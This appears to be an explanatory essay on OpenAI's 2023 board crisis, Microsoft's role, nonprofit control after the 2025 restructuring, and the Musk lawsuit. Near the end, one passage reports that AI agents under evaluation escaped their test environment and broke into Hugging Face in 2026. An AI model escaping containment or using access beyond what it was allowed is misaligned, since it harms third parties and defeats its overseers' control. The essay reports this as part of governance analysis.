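The directors held out for longer than many investors had expected, and an informal deadline late on Sunday afternoon passed without a deal. People working for Altman's return told the FT they were surprised that the board had made no effort to build support inside or outside the company. Employees had to choose between a popular chief executive and directors who had given no examples to support their accusation against him.

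Metz reported that Murati, the interim chief executive, had already moved to rehire Altman. The directors replaced her with Shear on Sunday night. The timing was awkward, because employees learned that they had a second new boss in three days and, within hours, that Microsoft would hire them all.

The board kept formal control after Sutskever changed sides on Monday, because Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still held three of its four seats and could outvote him. The FT's story ran in The Irish Times under a headline about the board standing firm, but it also quoted a memo from late Monday in which Makanju wrote that the two sides were going over "mutually acceptable options" and would speak again in the morning.

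Shear, whom the directors had hired to run OpenAI without Altman, helped to end the stand-off about two days later. On Tuesday he was talking to the remaining directors about a new board, and Altman and Taylor later published a message in which Altman credited him with a "key and constructive role". Shear welcomed Altman's return, writing that he was "deeply pleased" with the result, which he said had "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved".

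Murati has since argued that the company was close to collapse. According to 凤凰网科技, she said at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have broken up if Altman had not returned. In her quoted words, she said that she had realised the directors' decision could be catastrophic and had felt obliged to act quickly, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* also reported her as saying that the company would have "imploded" without her involvement. The two versions largely agree, because she was trying to bring Altman back, but in her own words she gives herself much of the credit.

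Murati now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, and avoided the interviewer's question about whether she still trusted Altman, so she has no obvious reason to exaggerate his importance. She may be right that OpenAI would have broken up that week, but this does not mean it could never have survived a change of chief executive. Looking back, she said she would have pushed for more information, more transparency and a better transition plan. With those, fewer people might have wanted to leave.

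### The terms of Altman's return

Altman kept Microsoft informed by text message as he negotiated on Tuesday. At one point he expected a board of five. He asked Nadella about one candidate, whose name is redacted in the court documents, and Nadella answered "No". Scott gave another candidate a "Strong strong no". Microsoft had no board seat and had said publicly that it did not want one, but its executives were helping to choose the directors, which GeekWire calls "something closer to a shadow veto".

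That description fits the candidates who disappeared from the list, but not Larry Summers. Smith warned Altman that Summers was "so mercurial" and "too risky" to rely on, because he would be deciding Altman's future. Altman replied that he would accept Summers anyway, and Summers joined the board. The texts also show only one side of the negotiation, since Altman still needed the directors who had fired him to agree. Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to support their case against OpenAI and Microsoft.

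The final terms left Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo as the only directors, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. The terms may also have fallen short of what Altman wanted, since D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, stayed on the board, and neither Altman nor Brockman rejoined it then. Altman regained a seat in March 2024.

Altman also had to accept an investigation into the events that led to his firing. His texts show that he had some influence over who would run it, which is unusual for the subject of an investigation. When he proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo to Microsoft, the plan was already for Taylor to handle the investigation. Taylor and Summers went on to oversee the law firm's review, and Altman later thanked both men for having "put their lives on hold" during the crisis. None of this proves that the two men favoured Altman, and the outgoing directors had also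 agreed to them.

Microsoft's non-voting observer could follow the board's discussions. This gave the company little formal control, but made it much less likely to get only 10 minutes' warning of a board decision again. In *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, Meyer (2023) judged that the company had done very well. It had kept its partnership with OpenAI, which Altman was running again, and no longer had to find $25 billion to hire his staff.

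## What the crisis showed about nonprofit control and safety

The FT's reporters wrote in The Irish Times that OpenAI had designed its structure to shield the directors from normal commercial pressure, but that the structure "tipped off a crisis" instead. Investors then put the board under "exactly the kind of outside pressure" that the structure was supposed to prevent. Minutes after the news broke, one investor had said that OpenAI was working as intended, even if the result devastated the company.

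OpenAI's nonprofit structure meant that its backers could not vote the directors out, so they put pressure on the board through job offers, promises to fund a rival and talk of lawsuits. The directors had the right to ignore this pressure, but the structure could not keep the company running if they did.

### Formal control and leverage

The events that the FT reported support a more exact argument:

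1. The nonprofit board had formal control of OpenAI, including the right to dismiss its chief executive.
2. OpenAI depended on staff, money and computing power, and the board could not force anyone to keep supplying them.
3. The people who supplied them could act together.
4. The board therefore could not sustain a decision that all of them opposed, unless it was willing to let the company collapse.

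The first two premises are true of many organisations. For example, a hospital's trustees can dismiss its director but cannot make the doctors stay. The third premise is unusual, and it was true at OpenAI mainly because Microsoft offered to employ the whole staff.

The conclusion applies only to decisions that staff, investors and Microsoft all oppose. If the investors had wanted Altman back but most of the researchers had not, the directors could probably have kept him out, because investors in an AI company gain little from reinstating a chief executive whom the researchers refuse to work for. The nonprofit board could therefore exercise real control over OpenAI, but in a serious dispute it needed the support of much of the staff.

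One objection is that the structure worked. Four directors fired Altman without asking the investors, then resisted pressure all weekend from some of the most powerful firms in technology. A board with Microsoft and the venture firms on it would probably not have fired him that way. The order of events also suggests that the investors could not have forced Altman's return alone. They pressed hardest on Saturday and Sunday, and the directors responded by appointing Shear. The board agreed to take Altman back only after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave.

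This is a good reason to think the structure gave the directors some protection from investors. But although the structure gave Microsoft no vote on the directors' decision, it did not stop Microsoft from offering jobs to the staff they needed. That offer was largely why the staff's threat to leave was credible.

The board may also have lost because it made no effort to build support, which surprised some of the people the FT spoke to. If the directors had persuaded a third of the researchers that Altman had misled the board, the staff might have split, and the third premise would have been false.

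The directors would have found it hard to explain the firing, though, because publishing Sutskever's memo could have exposed Murati as its main source. A better explanation might have won them more time or better terms, but it probably would not have persuaded most employees, many of whom had a financial reason to want Altman back.

The board's silence does not refute the argument from leverage. The directors could not compel people, so they had to persuade them, but they acted as though the legal right to decide was enough.

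### The directors' choice

An investor told the FT that the directors could stand firm and risk the company's collapse, or take Altman back to keep the mission alive. Compromise might also mean remaking the board "to ensure greater loyalty to the chief executive".

OpenAI's charter casts doubt on the investor's assumption that the mission would end with the company. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that criticised OpenAI's later restructuring, points out that the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whether or not OpenAI builds it. A director could therefore have accepted the end of OpenAI without abandoning the mission, if the alternative was safer.

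Whether refusing to compromise would have been safer depends on what the staff would have done. If nearly all of them had moved to Microsoft and resumed the same research under Altman, the nonprofit board would have kept formal control over a company with almost no staff. The people it was supposed to oversee would have worked for a business that owed its shareholders a return, and Altman would no longer have answered to a board with a duty to put safety first. In that case, compromise was clearly better for the safety mission, even on poor terms.

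The staff might instead have scattered among Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and new start-ups. That would probably have slowed the work for a while, since teams would have had to re-form and rebuild their systems. Directors who thought the whole field was moving too fast might have welcomed the delay, but those who feared a race between more competitors, each less careful than OpenAI, would have seen the breakup as a loss.

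Most employees might also have stayed once they saw that the board would not back down. In that case, standing firm would have served the mission best, because the directors would have kept the company intact and retained the power to oversee it. They would also have shown future chief executives that the board could enforce its decisions.

Nobody could know which of these would happen without testing the threat, and a failed test might have destroyed the company. Suppose a director thought a collapse would be worth nothing to the mission, and a compromise half as much as keeping full control of a working company. Standing firm was then the better bet only if the chance that the staff would stay was more than 50%. For a director who distrusted Altman so much that a compromise seemed worth only a tenth as much, the chance had to be more than just 10%. This may be why the directors held out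 longer than the investors expected, since they had just fired Altman for dishonesty and would have put a low value on having him back.

By Monday night, with nearly all the staff threatening to leave for Microsoft, compromise was probably the better choice for anyone who wanted OpenAI's work to continue under some nonprofit oversight. But it had a drawback, hinted at in the investor's account. A board chosen for its loyalty to the chief executive would be poorly placed to check him, and even independent successors would know what had happened to the last directors who tried.

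### The Economist and Chatham House

The Economist saw much the same irony as the FT but was harsher on the directors. It called the firing "amateurish" and said this added to the pressure from investors and employees. It also stressed that the board had always answered only to itself. Under the charter, directors were supposed to represent humanity, but the public had no way to remove them.

The Economist opened with a question that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had asked at a conference in Paris on 10 November. He asked whether people would have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit or from a company that one person controlled entirely, meaning to compare OpenAI favourably with Mark Zuckerberg's Meta. The remark aged badly, as eight days later his lawyers were preparing a Microsoft subsidiary for OpenAI's staff.

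On 21 November, before the agreement, the London policy institute Chatham House published *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands…* (2023). It wrote that outsiders could see the weekend as a fight between an idealistic model that put mission before profit and the realities of the technology industry, and that the model "appears to have lost". It judged Microsoft the likely winner whether Altman joined the company or returned to OpenAI, a prediction that held up well.

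Chatham House's account of the motive has held up less well. It described a conflict between a safety-minded Sutskever and a commercially minded Altman, and The Economist also suggested that the directors might have been worried about safety. Later evidence points mainly to lost trust. Both sources were cautious, however, and Chatham House said that personal rivalries or a threatened share sale might have played a part.

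The three readings also imply different remedies. If the structure was at fault, as the FT's analysis suggests, OpenAI needed a different one. More capable directors might have made the old structure work if the fault lay with the board's members. Chatham House was more worried that a few executives, companies and investors were deciding the future of AI while regulation lagged behind. That criticism would have applied even if the board had won, because four people would have made the decision in private. OpenAI had supported a three-month research project at Chatham House.

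The Economist's point about accountability seems the most useful of these. Directors who had to explain themselves to someone outside the company would have needed to prepare a case before acting, which might have spared them much of the trouble that followed.

### Nonprofit control after October 2025

OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge when it restructured in October 2025, but it dropped the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, used to have a claim on everything above the cap. It now owns ordinary shares in the company, OpenAI Group, and gains or loses in proportion with the other shareholders. OpenAI said that at closing the Foundation held 26%, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises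 more than tenfold over 15 years.

The exchange made the charity very rich. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By the end of that year, its shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025. *Not For Private Gain* accepts that the shares let the charity start spending sooner, but regrets the loss of the cap, which would have limited investors' influence if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful.

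Owning about a quarter of the shares would not normally give the Foundation control. It has control because it holds a special class of stock, whose powers appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create shares that carry votes for directors.
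- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured similar commitments, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The agreements partly address The Economist's complaint that the board answered only to itself. The Foundation must now give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, and its directors must be available to meet with that office twice a year.

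The company still depends on staff, money and computing power. If the Foundation's directors dismissed Altman, employees could threaten to leave again. But delaying a model is a much smaller step than firing the chief executive, and staff and investors have less reason to fight it. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information. He said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, notes that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in. The testimony is still some evidence that formal control can work on decisions that staff and investors are prepared to accept.

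The Foundation's independence is less certain. When the restructuring closed, all the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Transformer described the two boards as "virtually identical" and said that the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. The directors who sit on both boards must therefore look after the company's business and also restrain it.

In July 2026, OpenAI named two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both of its boards, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. OpenAI was then considering a stock market listing, possibly in 2027. Both banks are OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain considers a possible conflict of interest.

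In September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had left OpenAI in 2021, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported his view that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 a second director, besides Kolter, would serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano could fill that role if he stays off the company's board, but the memorandum specifies a "current" director, which may mean someone who already had a seat in 2025.

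The safety committee faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was evaluating had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about earlier containment failures. Its members are part-time, and the campaigners found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company.

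Not For Private Gain had opposed the restructuring, and a lack of public evidence does not prove that the committee lacks help. But the concern resembles Helen Toner's complaint that the old board could not judge OpenAI's safety processes because it relied on what Altman told it. The new committee can stop a release, but only if it learns of a problem in time.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit could have undone much of this arrangement. He sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaking a commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and of enriching themselves. He wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. He also asked for Altman's removal from the board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

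On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine in Oakland, California, unanimously rejected Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI after deliberating for about two hours. The jurors found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break those commitments also failed.

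The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* said that a written ruling would follow. Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals. The judge suggested that he would struggle, because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

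There was no public sign by early December 2026 that the Ninth Circuit had ruled. The restructured company therefore remains in place, and no court has decided whether OpenAI's founders created a charitable trust or, if so, whether they broke it.
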